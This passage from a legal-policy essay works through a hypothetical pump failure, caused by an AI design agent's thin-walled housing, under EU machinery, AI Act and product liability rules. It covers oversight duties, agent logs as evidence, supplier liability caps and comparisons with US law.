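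The result would be different if the company built a self-learning system into the pump to shut it down when the pressure rises. The Commission gives a similar system for pressure equipment as an example of a safety component. According to slides by VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, the Machinery Regulation requires third-party testing when self-evolving AI performs a safety function. The shutdown system, which might have saved the gardener's eye, would therefore face stricter rules than the AI that made the wall too thin. This makes some sense, because engineers can check a drawing before anyone uses the pump, but a shutdown system acts too quickly for anyone to check its decisions first.

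Even for that shutdown system, Article 14 would not apply directly. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery to a part of the AI Act that leaves the detailed requirements to separate product laws. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved, not dropped. However, the list of provisions the Commission must reproduce includes Article 14 but omits the deployer's duty to assign overseers, so some of the protection could still be lost.

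The AI Act already requires the pump company, as a user of the agent, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking their training and the context into account. Since July 2026, the law has stated explicitly that the company need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A course on what the agent's simulations leave out would be a sensible way to comply, but a general introduction to chatbots might also be enough.

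### Risk assessment and the technical file

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) points out that there is no transition period, so the pumps sold in March must comply.

The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, which means determining how people will use the machine, including misuse it can reasonably foresee, identifying the hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must first try to remove a hazard through the design, then add protective devices, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. For the pump, somebody should have written down that a closing valve causes a pressure surge. The company could then have made the wall thicker or, if that wasn't enough, added a relief valve. A warning in the manual to close valves slowly would have been the last resort.

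The regulation also requires parts to withstand the stresses of use. The manufacturer records the risk assessment, drawings, calculations and test results in a technical file, keeps it for ten years, and shows it to the authorities on request.

These duties remain the same when an agent does the design work. The manufacturer is the company that makes the machine, or has it designed or made, and sells it under its own name. The regulation's provisions on AI mainly concern machines that act autonomously or change their behaviour in use. DGUV Forum, a journal of the German accident insurers, calls AI tools for developing machines an "indirect" use of AI.

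The technical file doesn't have to include the agent's instructions, model version or log. It could contain a neat drawing, a simulation report for 16 bar and a risk assessment, written by the same agent, that omits pressure surges. Since an ordinary pump needs no outside approval, the first independent person to read the file might be an accident investigator. The company could reduce this danger with little effort by adding a page that names the person who chose the load cases and lists what nobody tested.

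### Strict liability for the burst housing

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. If the gardener's country is late, she can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

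Liability under the directive is strict, so the gardener doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Fast-closing valves are common in irrigation, so a pump that bursts when one shuts is very probably defective.

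Liability doesn't depend on whether an engineer or an agent set the wall thickness. The gardener has to prove that the pump was defective, so nobody needs to explain why the language model specified a thin wall. She can claim compensation for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The directive doesn't cover the nursery's broken greenhouse, because the nursery uses it only for business.

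Injured people often lack the technical information to prove a defect. If the gardener presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also contains several presumptions:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product is defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage |
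| The defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Technical or scientific complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The gardener would probably rely on the one for obvious malfunctions, which the directive illustrates with an exploding glass bottle. She could also argue that the housing violated the Machinery Regulation's rule that parts must withstand the stresses of use.

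Complexity matters more when a product's failure is harder to see. Suppose a patient receives a stent that an agent redesigned, and the vessel narrows again a year later. The cause could be the stent, the way the doctor placed it or the disease, and the patient can't easily have the stent removed for examination. The presumption would help, but the patient would still have to show that a defect in the stent was a likely cause.

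### A defect that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The pump company might argue that the agent's design looked sound and that none of its engineers had thought of pressure surges.

That argument would fail because engineers have been able to calculate pressure surges since the end of the 19th century. In a 1997 case between the Commission and the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same defence in the old directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

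The defence is also unlikely to help the manufacturer of a design that nobody can explain, such as the pixelated radio chips. The manufacturer couldn't escape liability by saying that its engineers did not understand the layout, because a defect is discoverable if an accessible test would have revealed it. The defence might succeed if the failure depended on a physical effect that science had not yet described, but this will be rare. Member states may exclude the defence for certain kinds of product when the public interest justifies it.

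### The agent's log as evidence

Because liability is strict, the pump company can't avoid it by producing a log that shows careful work. But if the housing had survived tests at 40 bar, the log would support the argument that the nursery had altered the pump. If the drawing was sound and one batch of castings was weak, the log would help the company recover the money from the foundry. It also helps engineers find other products with the same fault.

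The same log can seriously harm the company. Suppose it shows that the agent listed "transient pressure not assessed" among its warnings and that the engineer closed the report after four minutes. The gardener doesn't need this evidence to prove the defect, but it could support a separate negligence claim against the company, interest a prosecutor, and weaken the company's position in a dispute with its insurer.

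The duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has, so a missing log wouldn't automatically lead to a presumption of defect. That might tempt a company to keep no log, but it would then find it harder to rebut the other presumptions and would have little to show its suppliers. It would also still need the technical file.

The court may require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. So a company whose agent makes thousands of tool calls to design one housing should be able to produce a short account of the main decisions, with links to the underlying files.

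### Who pays in the end

If more than one company is liable, the gardener can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves.

| Company | Is it liable to the gardener? |
|---|---|
| Pump company | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Foundry | Probably not, if it followed the pump company's drawing |
| Provider of the design agent | Unsettled, because software is a product but the agent is no part of the pump |
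| Provider of the language model | Unsettled, and harder to establish because the model is one step further from the pump |

The gardener could argue that the agent is a defective product that caused her injury through the pump. The provider would probably reply that the agent produces drafts for engineers to check, so nobody is entitled to expect every draft to be safe. That argument is good if the provider marketed the agent as an assistant, but weaker if it marketed the agent as a replacement for the design department. The engineer's poor review wouldn't by itself free the provider from liability, because under the directive a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed.

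A provider's liability may depend largely on what it delivers. The directive treats a digital manufacturing file as a product if it contains the information needed to make an object by controlling a machine such as a mill or 3D printer. A provider that sells a finished file for the housing therefore takes on more risk than one that rents out an agent that the pump company uses to make its own file. Information alone is not a product, so written advice to use a thinner wall would probably fall outside the directive. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

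The pump company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the gardener, but companies can limit what they owe each other. Software suppliers commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap their own liability at the past year's fees. Suppose the gardener receives €400,000 and the pump company pays €12,000 a year for the agent. Even if the company proves that the agent was at fault, such a cap limits its recovery to €12,000, or 3% of the damages. The company and its insurer bear the other €388,000. Under some national laws, these caps are unenforceable in cases of intent or gross negligence. The agent's provider will usually have a similar contract with the company that trained the model, so that company bears very little of the cost.

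Nissenbaum criticised such disclaimers in 1996. The directive helps injured people but leaves business customers to negotiate their own terms. A large car maker may get better terms, while a pump company with 40 employees will probably have to accept the standard ones.

The AI Act will give some companies a stronger position with their AI suppliers once its high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028. A provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI models, tools and services will then have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 changes made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which Squire Patton Boggs put at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in most cases. Under the same rules, a company that makes somebody else's AI system high-risk by changing its purpose can take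 on a provider's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. A lift maker might do this by using its design model to control the doors. The original provider must then supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, as many providers presumably will in their terms.

The pump company will have no such rights, because its design agent is not high-risk, but it can ask for the same things in its contract. It should also ask for notice before the model changes and for help with evidence after an accident. A list of known failure modes that mentioned pressure surges would have been worth far more to the company than a €12,000 refund.

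### Claims that depend on fault

The nursery could still sue for its greenhouse under national law, but in most cases it would have to prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

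The withdrawal has a limited effect on the pump case. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't have given the nursery access to the design agent's log. The presumption would have applied to other AI systems only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The nursery still has to rely on one of 27 sets of national rules, depending on where the accident happens.

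In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Manufacturers are strictly liable for a faulty casting, but for a faulty design many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The gardener could easily show this with a thicker wall. US litigants can usually demand far more documents than European ones, so the gardener would very probably obtain the agent's log, and a jury could award punitive damages if the log showed reckless disregard for safety. Whether software counts as a product is less settled than in the EU. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but other courts may decide differently.

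### Does strict liability make oversight duties unnecessary?

A company that pays for every injury its defective products cause has a reason to prevent those injuries, whether or not a law requires human oversight. It also knows its products better than a legislator does. The pump company might find that a €5,000 surge test prevents more injuries than a second engineer who reads the agent's report. A detailed oversight rule could lead it to pay for the engineer and skip the test. Strict liability also applies to every product, including the bicycle pedal, so no one has to decide which AI systems are high-risk.

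*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines when this reasoning fails. Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, or when injured people are unlikely to sue. Regulation is less effective when the authorities know less about the risk than the company does.

The pump company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose it sells 200,000 pumps, one in 10,000 injures somebody, and each injury costs €400,000. The 20 injuries cost €8 million in total. If the company is worth €1 million and has no insurance, it can lose at most €1 million. A test programme that costs €1.5 million and prevents all the injuries would clearly benefit society, but it would cost the company more than bankruptcy. Insurance can solve part of this problem, especially if the insurer demands a surge test before it covers the pump, but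 an insurer that can't judge an agent's work may charge everyone more.

Liability also works slowly, and compensation cannot restore the gardener's sight. If the first housing bursts after two years, an agent that designs 50 products a year may have repeated the same flaw in 100 designs by then. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the manufacturer places the product on the market, so the company may owe nothing for a housing that corrodes for twelve years before it bursts.

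The case for duties that apply before an accident is therefore strong, but that doesn't mean the EU should extend Article 14 to design agents. The Machinery Regulation already requires a risk assessment before sale, and a competent one would have identified the pressure surge. But it doesn't require somebody other than the agent to choose the loads and record the choice. If the technical file had to include this, a pump maker would spend an extra hour or two per design, and the rule would apply equally to a company whose engineers still do all the work.
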